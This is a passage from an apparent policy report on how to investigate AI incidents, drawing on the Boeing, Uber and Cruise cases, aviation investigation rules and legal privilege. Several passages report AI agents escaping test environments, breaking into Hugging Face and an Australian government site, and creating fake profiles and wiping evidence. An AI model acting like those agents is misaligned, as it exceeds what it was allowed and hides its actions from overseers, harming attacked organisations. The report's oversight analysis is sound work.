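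Boeing got no credit for disclosure because it had not reported the crime in time. Prosecutors wrote that for the first six months its response had "frustrated" their investigation. Boeing then pointed out important documents and witnesses, organised a large volume of evidence it was already required to produce, and eventually shared all the relevant facts it knew about the people involved.

The 2021 agreement and its 2025 replacement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), had these main terms:

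| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | Nothing |
| Boeing's own safety and compliance work | No fixed amount | At least $455 million |
| Outside check | None, only reports from Boeing | A consultant |
| Length | Three years | Two years |

The Justice Department announced a settlement with Boeing of more than $2.5 billion in 2021, but less than a tenth of it was a penalty. Most of the rest went to airlines for the grounding of their aircraft, and Boeing could subtract whatever it had already paid them. The penalty equaled the amount Boeing had estimated it would save by avoiding simulator training for pilots. Paying back only what it gained leaves a company no worse off for the crime itself, so a penalty of this size would deter only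 a company that was certain to be caught.

Cooperation lowered Boeing's penalty. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the company got a two-point deduction for cooperating and accepting responsibility. Without it, the bottom of the fine range would have been $97 million higher, at about $341 million. The deduction was generous, given that Boeing started cooperating six months late.

In October 2021 prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud. *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* (Koenig, 2022) reports that his lawyers called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials. The jury acquitted him on all four remaining counts, and prosecutors charged nobody else. They had justified not requiring a monitor partly on the grounds that senior managers had not facilitated the deception and few employees took part. The case against Boeing therefore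 rested on the conduct of two technical pilots, one of whom a jury had acquitted.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. On 14 May prosecutors declared Boeing in breach because it had not built an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. They later explained that Boeing's own assessments had identified out-of-sequence factory work as a safety risk, but senior executives had given priority to moving aircraft through the factories. The staff responsible for preventing fraud took no part in those assessments. Prosecutors had relied largely on Boeing's own reports to check whether it was improving compliance as promised.

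In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. By May 2025 prosecutors had given up both the guilty plea and the monitor. The new agreement instead requires Boeing to hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing. It also requires Boeing to spend $455 million on itself. When the US Department of Justice proposed the same sum for the failed plea, it described the amount as about 75% more than Boeing had planned to spend. If so, only about $195 million was new money.

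O'Connor let prosecutors drop the charge in November 2025, but he harshly criticized their reasons. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called their fear of losing at trial "unserious", because they had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. Prosecutors had pointed to Forkner's acquittal, but O'Connor answered that Forkner had presented himself as a scapegoat for Boeing's culture, which the government itself blamed. He thought the agreement failed to secure "the necessary accountability", but under the case law he could not refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with it.

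The families had been fighting the department since 2021. In February 2020, the department had wrongly told their representative that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and it later apologised for what it described as an internal miscommunication. A court ruled that the families were crime victims with a right to be consulted, and that prosecutors had violated this right by negotiating the first agreement in secret. But the families got no remedy. The Fifth Circuit appeals court told them in 2023 that their challenge was premature, then ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that Boeing's breach had ended the first agreement, so there was nothing left to challenge. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, called this a bait-and-switch in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

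The court also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, which some families supported, and that it had no power to review the dismissal itself. It refused a rehearing in May 2026 and closed the case in June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing's obligations continue until at least May 2027, and prosecutors can refile the charge if the company breaks them.

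In the department's favour, the two agreements provided $944.5 million for the families, nearly twice the maximum criminal fine of $487.2 million. The families also kept the right to sue, and in August 2026 a jury awarded one victim's family $29 million, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

Boeing still does poorly on the three-part test of accountability. It paid a lot, but its original penalty only equalled its savings. No individual was convicted. The public got a signed admission and, in 2025, a useful account of what had gone wrong in the factories. But Boeing admitted only to deceiving one FAA group, and a trial might have revealed what people higher up knew.

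### Uber

In November 2016 hackers told the ride-hailing company Uber that they had stolen data on about 57 million passengers and drivers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the agency under oath ten days before. He did not tell the FTC about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

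The breach stayed secret until after Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017. Sullivan gave him a misleading account of it, but Uber's lawyers investigated and found the truth. That November, Uber dismissed Sullivan and disclosed the breach to the public and the FTC. Khosrowshahi had not taken part in the cover-up, so he had little to lose personally from exposing it.

In July 2022, federal prosecutors in San Francisco signed a non-prosecution agreement with Uber. The company admitted that its staff had concealed the breach from the FTC and agreed to help prosecute Sullivan. It paid no criminal fine. Prosecutors gave weight to the new management's investigation and disclosure, a 20-year privacy settlement with the FTC, and the $148 million that Uber had paid to the states in 2018.

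Uber's cooperation helped prosecutors obtain evidence they could use in court. Khosrowshahi and a former Uber lawyer who had received immunity both testified against Sullivan. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and of concealing a crime. He received three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service, although prosecutors had wanted 15 months in prison. On appeal, he argued among other things that the agreements with the hackers had retroactively authorised their access, so there had been no crime to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this and upheld the conviction in March 2025.

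This is the best result of the three on individual responsibility, but Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time of the breach, faced no charge even though he had known about the payment. The judge reportedly asked why not. The company paid a substantial sum, but it went to the states and was as much for the breach itself as for the cover-up. The public learned much more than it would have from a corporate settlement alone, because Sullivan insisted on a trial, where witnesses had to explain the decisions in open court.

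Sullivan's crime was also simple to investigate. Prosecutors had to prove what he knew and whom he misled, and they had messages and contracts that showed both. They could use the same approach against someone like the head of policy in the hospital example, who deleted a report's mention of an earlier escape.

### Cruise

Cruise's managers knew by the morning after the accident that their car had dragged the pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. It found that over 100 employees had learned of the dragging before staff met officials on 3 October 2023, and that some of them conducted the meetings. Those who did planned to play a video and let it "speak for itself", according to the findings that Cruise published. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from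 seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licensed Cruise to carry passengers, waited even longer for the video. According to a staff member's declaration to the CPUC, the commission asked Cruise for information on 5 October and received the video on 19 October. Cruise had not offered it earlier.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Less than a year later, Cruise admitted to filing a false report intending to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. The two conclusions do not flatly contradict each other, because the law firm had concentrated on the meetings and the criminal charge concerned the written report. But the company's own inquiry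 had reached the more lenient conclusion, and an investigator should be wary of accepting such an inquiry's judgment of what people intended.

The inquiry also had an obvious gap. Smith (2024) noticed that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about those of its owner, General Motors, which was also a client of Quinn Emanuel. AI developers can have powerful investors or parent companies too, so the terms of an internal inquiry should state whether it covers them.

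Cruise's cooperation was nevertheless valuable. Besides the published findings and the privileged documents, the company provided prosecutors with witnesses and factual presentations. But Cruise cooperated only after learning that prosecutors had opened an investigation. The case therefore shows what leniency can obtain from a company already under investigation, but provides little evidence about whether it prompts companies to come forward.

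The official penalties were small:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Federal road-safety regulator | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 |
| CPUC | $112,500 |

The first of these figures comes from *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The CPUC's penalty was the maximum allowed, $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. It paid the injured woman $8 million, nearly four times what it paid all three authorities together.

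A different regulator imposed the penalty that hurt Cruise most. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after the accident, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless operations nationwide. In December 2024 GM decided to stop funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition, according to Fortune (2024). The suspension can't have been the only reason for GM's decision, but Cruise would certainly have paid much more than $2 million to avoid it. State officials have no equivalent permit to take away from a developer whose AI agents attack another company.

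GM decided to close Cruise's robotaxi business only a month after the deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors had secured three years of safety obligations from a company that would soon have no robotaxis. They could still prosecute Cruise for breaking the agreement, but that threat carried little weight because GM was already closing the business.

As far as the public record shows, the only consequence for individuals at Cruise was losing their jobs. Nine people left in December 2023, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. The chief executive and two other senior managers also left. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a judge released GM and some of its top executives from an investor lawsuit over earlier claims about how autonomous Cruise's cars were. The judge found that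 the challenged statements had come from others, including Cruise's former chief.

Cruise did best at making the facts public. Its published findings included how many employees had known about the dragging and how they had planned to handle the meetings, details missing from the prosecutors' short announcement. But the CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024), so the fullest public account of Cruise's conduct is still the one its own lawyers wrote.

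## Safety investigations kept apart from punishment

Leniency from a prosecutor doesn't help an engineer who has committed no crime. But what that engineer tells an investigator after an AI accident may still lead to the engineer being fired or the employer losing a lawsuit. Aviation authorities reduce the fear of such consequences by keeping safety investigations separate from the regulators, prosecutors and courts that decide penalties and liability. Those bodies gather much of their own evidence.

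Wei and Heim studied nine industries and found that few reporting systems combine learning with punishment. They also mention that a regulator left in charge of everything may not want to hear about incidents that make its own work look bad.

### How aviation investigators work

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rule for accident investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Under it, an investigation's only aim is to prevent further accidents, and countries must keep it separate from any proceedings to apportion blame or liability. They must also withhold witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and investigators' opinions from other uses, unless a competent authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations.

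In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. Its rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), describe an investigation as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", but the board has strong powers. From the moment of a serious accident, the airline has to preserve the wreckage, the recordings and its internal documents about the event. Investigators can enter the site, take away records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. They alone decide when and how to test the evidence. An AI investigator with the same powers could have required OpenAI to keep its main attacking model in a form that outsiders could test.

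The board has only about 400 employees, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, so it borrows expertise from the companies involved. It can make an aircraft's manufacturer, the airline or the pilots' union a "party" to the investigation. Only the aviation regulator, the FAA, has a right to take part. A party supplies technical staff who work under the board's direction and should not have been directly involved in the accident. It must also hand over the findings of any internal review it carries out because of the accident.

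The board does not admit lawyers, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Each representative signs an NTSB form certifying that they are taking part to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. The form also states that the facts they learn may eventually be used in court. Companies accept these terms largely because they see the evidence early, which lets them correct a dangerous fault and argue about what the evidence means.

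That second benefit worries the lawyers who represent victims. Kreindler's *NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review* points out that the parties are very often potential defendants, which gives them a conflict of interest. The board partly offsets this by usually appointing several parties whose interests clash. An airline, for example, has good reason to notice if the manufacturer blames the pilots too quickly. METR's investigation at OpenAI had no party with opposing interests. Hugging Face would have been the natural choice, since it had its own logs and no wish to protect OpenAI.

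The board can remove a party that withholds information or disrupts the investigation. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published details of the crash and blamed the driver. Tesla said it had already withdrawn. In June 2024 the board punished Boeing for giving journalists unpublished information about the panel that blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft. Boeing remained a party but lost access to the evidence the investigation was producing. The board also subpoenaed the company to appear at a hearing and reported its conduct to the Justice Department.

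Losing access hurts a company that wants to influence the findings, but it may matter little to one that would rather not take part. The board can expel a company without losing evidence because it can still subpoena everything it needs. METR had no subpoena power and depended on OpenAI's consent.

### What the American rules protect

The best-known protection applies to only one kind of accident report. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a board report in a civil action for damages over the accident it describes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) distinguishes this report, which gives the probable cause, from the investigator's factual report. A victim's family can therefore use the factual report to show an aircraft's recorded speed but has to prove the cause with its own experts.

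The distinction between facts and conclusions can fail if investigators put both in one document. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case about a helicopter part in which a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. One side had argued that the facts in the report were admissible. Investigators of AI incidents should publish the timeline, logs and test results separately from their conclusions, so that victims can use them in court.

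The ban applies to damages suits and does not mention criminal trials or regulators' penalties. It covers the board's report but not what witnesses say. The board itself does not punish anyone, but it usually publishes its interview transcripts, and its rules let it share factual information with other agencies. Its investigations have priority over other federal investigations, but it gives way to the FBI if the attorney general decides that an intentional crime may have caused the accident.

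Each witness may bring one representative of their choice, who can be a lawyer but may not argue for the employer's interests. The board also tries not to frighten people. In March 2024 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to senators that Boeing had not given her the names of the workers who might have handled the panel. A week later, after receiving the names, she wrote that the attention to individual front-line workers might discourage them from talking.

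### Confidential reports and limited immunity

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA handed the scheme to NASA the following year.

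A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA a report of something that went wrong. NASA returns a dated receipt and removes the names before anyone outside the scheme sees the report. If the FAA later learns of the same event from another source, it can still find that the person broke a rule, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions:

- The breach was inadvertent.
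- It involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in breach of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the breach, or of becoming aware of it.

This immunity is deliberately narrow. It does not cover someone who broke a rule on purpose, and NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. The scheme is therefore a model for AI near misses, such as an agent escaping a test environment without doing harm, but it would not protect an engineer after a serious incident that had hurt somebody.

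A reporting scheme for AI engineers would also need to offer a different reward. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to act against. AI engineers, who have no licences, fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a government can protect them only by restricting what their employers may do.

### Whether protection brings more reports

A 2001 Danish law required aviation staff to report safety incidents and protected them from punishment if they did so within 72 hours, with exceptions for accidents, sabotage and drug or alcohol abuse. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic control service, wrote that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Much of the increase came from minor events that nobody had reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which are easier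 to compare over time, rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

Even a threefold increase is impressive. But the law both protected people who reported and made it an offence not to report, so the figures cannot show how much of the increase came from each measure.

Such numbers are easy to over-interpret, as an American example shows. In 2008 the FAA began introducing a scheme that let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. Recorded errors rose by 53% between the 2009 and 2010 financial years, from 1,234 to 1,887, and the FAA said that controllers had become more willing to report. The Transportation Department's inspector general was not convinced, because the count had also risen by 39% at the control centres where computers had been detecting errors automatically for years. At least part of the overall rise was probably due to controllers making more errors.

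AI developers could run the same check, because software records much of what their agents do. If staff reports of escapes double while an automatic search of transcripts finds the usual number, staff have become more candid. If both double, the agents have become more dangerous. NASA's scheme has received more than two million reports, but it has no such comparison for most of them. The reports describe in detail how things go wrong, but they can't be used to measure how often.

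### Protected evidence in English health care

England has gone further than the United States in protecting what witnesses say. Since October 2023, its Health Services Safety Investigations Body has investigated risks to patients under the Health and Care Act 2022. It can enter hospitals, take documents and require people to answer questions. Anyone who deliberately obstructs or knowingly misleads it commits an offence, as does any staff member who improperly reveals what a witness said.

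The Act protects nearly everything the body holds in connection with an investigation from disclosure. Police, employers, professional regulators and coroners (who investigate unexplained deaths) normally have to ask the High Court for it. The court weighs the interests of justice against the risk that disclosure would deter future witnesses and hold back improvements in safety. The body may also disclose material if necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. Its final reports are normally inadmissible in proceedings to decide liability.

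But the protection covers the investigators' copy of a document, not the original. A court or regulator can still demand patients' records from the hospital. Without this rule, a hospital could hide an embarrassing document by giving it to the safety investigators.

The arrangement is new and may change. In July 2025 a review for the government by Penny Dash recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. One organisation would then hold both the protected statements and the power to punish. Even if the legal barrier between its departments were sound, a nurse afraid of punishment would be unlikely to find it as reassuring as a separate organisation.

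British judges have had to decide where such protection ends. After a vintage jet crashed onto a road at the Shoreham air show in August 2015, killing 11 people, police asked the High Court for evidence held by the air accident investigators. The court gave them the cockpit footage but refused them the pilot's statements and the investigators' test results, because it feared that people would stop speaking openly to investigators. Prosecutors still had enough evidence to try the pilot for manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

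### An engineer and an ignored warning

The Shoreham ruling suggests a workable rule for AI, under which safety investigators can keep testimony and opinions confidential but prosecutors still have access to anything that existed before the investigators arrived.

Suppose an engineer tells a safety investigator that she warned her manager in writing about an open network connection and that he ignored her. She also says she then started the test herself because she did not want to delay a release. Agents used the connection to break into another company.

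| Evidence | Can prosecutors get it? |
|---|---|
| Her written warning and any reply | Yes, from the company |
| Logs, agents' transcripts and the record that she started the test | Yes, from the company |
| What she told the safety investigator | Only if a court orders it |
| Her opinion that the release date decided the matter | Only if a court orders it, though they can ask her themselves |
| The safety investigator's drafts and private analysis | Only if a court orders it |
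| Messages that someone deleted, or lies told to the investigator | Yes, and the investigator should report them |

The manager can still face charges, because prosecutors can use the engineer's warning to prove what she told him and the logs to prove what happened next. They cannot use what she honestly tells investigators to convict her, although the company's records would show her part in the incident.

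Prosecutors may not know the warning exists. If the safety investigator tells them, the investigator is in effect using the engineer's statement against her and her manager, but if nobody tells them, an important document may stay in the company's files. The best solution is for the investigator to publish that somebody warned a manager on a certain date and that the test went ahead, without publishing the testimony. A prosecutor who reads the report can then demand the message. The engineer should know before her interview that this may happen.

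If the manager admits to the safety investigator that he read the warning and did not care, prosecutors cannot use the admission to prove recklessness. But he would probably never have admitted this to a prosecutor, and because he told the investigator, other developers learn that a release date can override a safety warning.

American rules would not protect this engineer properly, since her interview could appear in a public file. The English rules would keep it confidential, but her colleagues could easily guess who had sent the warning, so a law for AI would also have to bar her employer from dismissing her for talking. Company representatives should also stay out of interviews about management decisions. In American aviation cases, the parties' representatives often sit in and ask questions, which is useful when the subject is engine parts but intimidating for someone describing what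 her boss did.

### A cyber board without subpoenas

In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes as modeled on the NTSB. About half its members were government officials, and the rest came from outside government, many from technology and security companies. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to volunteer information.

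The board's best work was a 2024 report on Chinese hackers who had read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had left an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months, and it criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft had cooperated fully, which shows that a voluntary inquiry can reach harsh conclusions. But Microsoft could not easily refuse because it sold a lot of software to the government, and an AI developer with fewer government contracts might refuse to cooperate.

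The board had other weaknesses. Biden's order required it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, a Russian operation that had reached several federal agencies, but it reviewed a separate security flaw instead and never reported on SolarWinds. Its members worked part-time, and some had jobs at competitors of the companies they might have to judge. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed them all while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. Congress had never written the board into law or given its members fixed terms, so the administration could dismiss them without a court ruling or a vote.

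### Proposals for an AI investigator

Arnold and Llerena called for a federal investigator in the *Guardian* in September 2026, and Common Dreams' *Urgency Is Real* quotes them at length. The investigator would compel evidence and examine the AI systems involved. To reassure developers, Arnold and Llerena propose opening investigations only after clear triggers, limiting each one to the incident, protecting certain confidential information by law and giving one agency priority.

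Most of this is sensible, but the priority rule needs careful wording. The NTSB's priority lets it see the evidence and interview witnesses first, but its rules leave other agencies free to investigate. If "one agency" meant that the others had to stop, Congress would shut out the state attorneys general, who have done most of the official investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A federal body could do the interviews and tests first while Alabama and California kept their subpoenas.

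A rule limiting investigations to the incident would also have to allow for earlier causes. METR's terms kept it from examining much of what preceded the July attack. A safer rule would let investigators follow any evidence about the causes of the incident, whatever its date.

Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill later that month. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that it would create a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint members for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ its own engineers and forensic experts, and examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight. It would work separately from enforcement and assign no legal fault.

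These terms would correct the main flaws of the Cyber Safety Review Board, but barring the board from assigning fault is not enough to protect the engineer in the example. She also needs to know that a prosecutor or her employer cannot get her statement just by asking the board for it, so Congress should add something close to the English rule.

Another weakness is that the bill covers only attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The government counts information technology as a critical sector, so Hugging Face might qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that. The bill would not cover an incident in which a model helped someone make a weapon.

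The breach of a statistics website used by Services Australia, the Australian government's social services agency, probably would too. OpenAI's agents broke into the site in June 2026. The company learned of this in August and, according to the Australian prime minister, told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox. Annex 13 deals with investigations that cross borders by giving the countries where an aircraft was designed, built and registered the right to take part, wherever it crashes. An equivalent for AI would let Australia lead an inquiry into the harm there while American investigators obtained the records from OpenAI.

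*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, by Ortega (2025), goes further by proposing that one government agency both investigate incidents and order changes. Developers would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. It could test the model, see some of its internals and establish the cause, then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. In American aviation, the NTSB only recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to require them. Ortega's plan would get dangerous faults corrected sooner, but engineers would know that the people interviewing them could impose expensive changes on their employer. The plan also covers only models already released to the public, so it would exclude an internal test like OpenAI's.

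Ortega proposes a good way to decide which events should trigger an investigation. Before releasing a model, a developer would write out its argument that the model poses no threat to national security. Anything that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. For example, if the developer had claimed that its agents could not leave a test environment, an agent escaping even once would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt.

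Congress is not close to enacting any of these ideas. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both parties have shown some interest since, and a further proposal was reported in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). In early December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Better enforcement would produce more subpoenas, but nervous engineers would still have no one they could safely talk to.

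### What does not carry over from aviation

The NTSB investigates well over a thousand aviation accidents a year, mostly involving small aircraft, and its staff learn from repetition. Serious AI incidents are much rarer, so a permanent investigative body might have little to do between them. It could examine a sample of lesser incidents, such as those that led OpenAI to notify 100 outside organisations. It would then have trained staff and working tools when something worse happened.

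A harder problem for confidential reporting is that only a few companies train the most powerful models. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so once NASA removes the name from a report, it could have come from almost any of them. A report that describes a model's unusual escape from a particular kind of test may identify the company at once and the team soon afterwards. The operator of an AI scheme would have to delay publication or combine several reports into one, and would lose some useful detail.

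Independent experts are scarce. Many of those who understand these systems work or used to work for the developers, or hope to work with them. At a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, participants noted that government AI safety institutes have the greatest technical expertise but no enforcement powers, and that such powers would damage the friendly relations that get them early access to models. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises the meeting, recommends formal channels between the institutes and regulators. An investigating board could borrow an institute's staff for each case and use its own power to subpoena developers, so the institute would not need enforcement powers.

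Even the institutes may have conflicts of interest. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents under test had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence, according to Fortune (2026). An institute that runs such a test should not investigate it. AI systems also cannot yet make up for the shortage of people, given how many mistakes they made in analysing the Hugging Face attack.

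Speed also matters more in AI investigations than in aviation. The NTSB commonly takes one to two years to finish a major investigation. Aircraft types stay in service for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model several times before an investigation of that length ends. The NTSB also publishes a preliminary report, usually within about a month, and can issue urgent recommendations at any point. An investigator of AI incidents should put most of its effort into these early reports and recommendations, and the developer should have to keep the model involved available until the final report is published.

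Aircraft and AI investigations differ most in how easily people agree on causes. Aircraft investigators can usually agree on how metal breaks. After the Hugging Face attack, people disagreed about whether to explain it by the agents' own behaviour or by the choices of those who ran the test. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* described this debate within days. One commentator quoted by Fortune objected to calling the agents in the Anthropic incidents "rogue" because, in his view, they had only done what people told them to.

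Both explanations may be partly right, and they lead to different remedies. Naming an official "probable cause" could end the debate too early, particularly as courts will not review the NTSB's findings. An investigator of AI incidents would do better to list the contributing causes, including managers' decisions, and state how strong the evidence is for each. It should also release as much of the data as it safely can, so that researchers who favour another explanation can test it.

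## Privilege, trade secrets and user data

When developers resist handing over evidence, they usually object that a document contains confidential legal advice, would reveal a trade secret, or includes users' private conversations, rather than refusing outright. Each objection protects a legitimate interest, but a company can also use it to withhold records that are merely embarrassing.

### What legal privilege covers

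In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court decided how attorney-client privilege works when the client is a company. Upjohn, a drug maker, suspected that its subsidiaries had bribed foreign officials. Its chief lawyer sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed many of them, and the tax authorities then demanded the answers. The court protected the answers, reasoning that lawyers cannot advise a company unless employees at every level can tell them what happened. But it held that privilege covers only what people tell the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so the tax authorities could still ask the managers the same questions. An investigator can therefore ask an engineer what she saw even if she has already told the company's lawyer, but cannot ask what she said to the lawyer.

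OpenAI blurred this distinction in its copyright litigation. It had trained early models on two datasets of pirated books, which it deleted in mid-2022. Its lawyers first told the authors suing it that it deleted them "due to their non-use". The company later withdrew that explanation and said it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion. In *Opinion & Order*, the federal judge, Stein (2026), called this wording "inartful" and criticised OpenAI's lawyers for telling a witness not to answer a question about unprivileged facts. But he overturned a magistrate judge's finding that OpenAI had lost its privilege. The statement about non-use revealed no legal advice, so it did not entitle the authors to see the lawyers' messages.

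A company can also lose privilege if it defends itself by saying it believed in good faith that its conduct was legal, because it may then have to reveal the advice behind that belief. OpenAI avoided this by promising not to use such a defence. Privilege also fails if there is probable cause to think that a communication furthered a crime or fraud and was intended to. The magistrate judge read a sample of OpenAI's documents in private and found that the authors suing the company had not met this test, and Stein agreed.

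### Reports that lawyers commission

Adding a lawyer to an ordinary business conversation does not make it privileged, although companies try to use lawyers this way. In 2022 the Justice Department accused Google of training employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails and ask for advice they did not need. After an incident, the more important version of this tactic is to have a law firm hire the technical investigators and then claim that their report is confidential. US judges have repeatedly considered such claims after data breaches.

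| Company | Ruling | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Target (2015) | Mostly protected | The retailer ran two inquiries, one for the card companies and another to inform its lawyers |
| Capital One (2020) | Produce the report | The bank already had a contract with the same security firm for the same work, and gave the report to about 50 employees and four regulators |
| Clark Hill (2021) | Produce the report | The law firm claimed to have run two inquiries, but the judge found little sign of a separate business one. It had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI |
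| Rutter's (2021) | Produce the report | The convenience-store chain's own witness said he was not expecting a lawsuit when it commissioned the work |

The judges mainly asked whether the company would have needed much the same report even if nobody was going to sue. An AI developer would find it hard to argue that it wouldn't have, because it has to know how its agents escaped before it can safely run them again, and the EU's code of practice requires a root cause analysis anyway.

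However, the rulings also discourage companies from putting their findings in writing. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to data breaches and found that lawyers often tell security firms to leave out recommendations or write no report at all. Other companies then learn nothing from the breach, and even the victim's own engineers may never see a proper explanation. An investigator can reduce this risk by agreeing at the start that technical staff will write a factual account for the authorities, with no claim of privilege, while the lawyers keep their own analysis separate.

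English law is different. Advice from a lawyer is privileged, but for this purpose the "client" includes only the employees authorised to seek that advice, so interviews with other staff may not qualify. Those interviews are still protected if their main purpose is to prepare for litigation that the company reasonably expects. In 2018 the Court of Appeal applied this rule to ENRC, a mining company that had investigated allegations of bribery before the Serious Fraud Office opened a criminal case. The court accepted that ENRC had reasonably expected a prosecution, and that trying to avoid one counted as preparing for it. A developer could make the same argument soon after a serious incident, but it would be weaker if there were no obvious crime to prosecute.

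### Why companies fear sharing with one authority

Most US courts hold that a company that voluntarily shows a privileged document to one outsider cannot withhold it from others. If a developer gives prosecutors its lawyers' analysis, the incident's victims can demand it too, and a confidentiality agreement with the prosecutors usually does not prevent this. Cruise took that risk when it gave prosecutors privileged documents under a limited waiver. An oral summary can have the same effect. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a law firm had told the Securities and Exchange Commission the substance of its interview notes, and a judge ordered it to give the notes to executives the commission was suing.

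A federal judge can order that disclosure in a pending case does not waive privilege, but an investigator with no case in court cannot get such an order. English courts are more willing than American ones to let a company share a privileged document for one purpose only. Congress solved the problem for banks in 2006 by letting them show privileged papers to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule would suit a federal AI investigator.

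US prosecutors used to press companies to give up their privilege. A 2003 policy let them count a waiver in a company's favour, and companies facing charges felt they had little choice. Lawyers' groups and former officials objected that employees would stop being frank with company lawyers, and senators introduced a bill to ban the practice. In August 2008 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to ask for waivers. They now ask for the facts: who did what, when, who knew about it and which documents prove it. A company can provide these without handing over its lawyers' notes. Given *Herrera*, organising the facts by topic is safer than recounting each interview.

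### Three documents after a harmful release

Suppose a model attacks a hospital's computers a week after its release. An investigator asks the developer for three documents, and the developer claims privilege over all of them.

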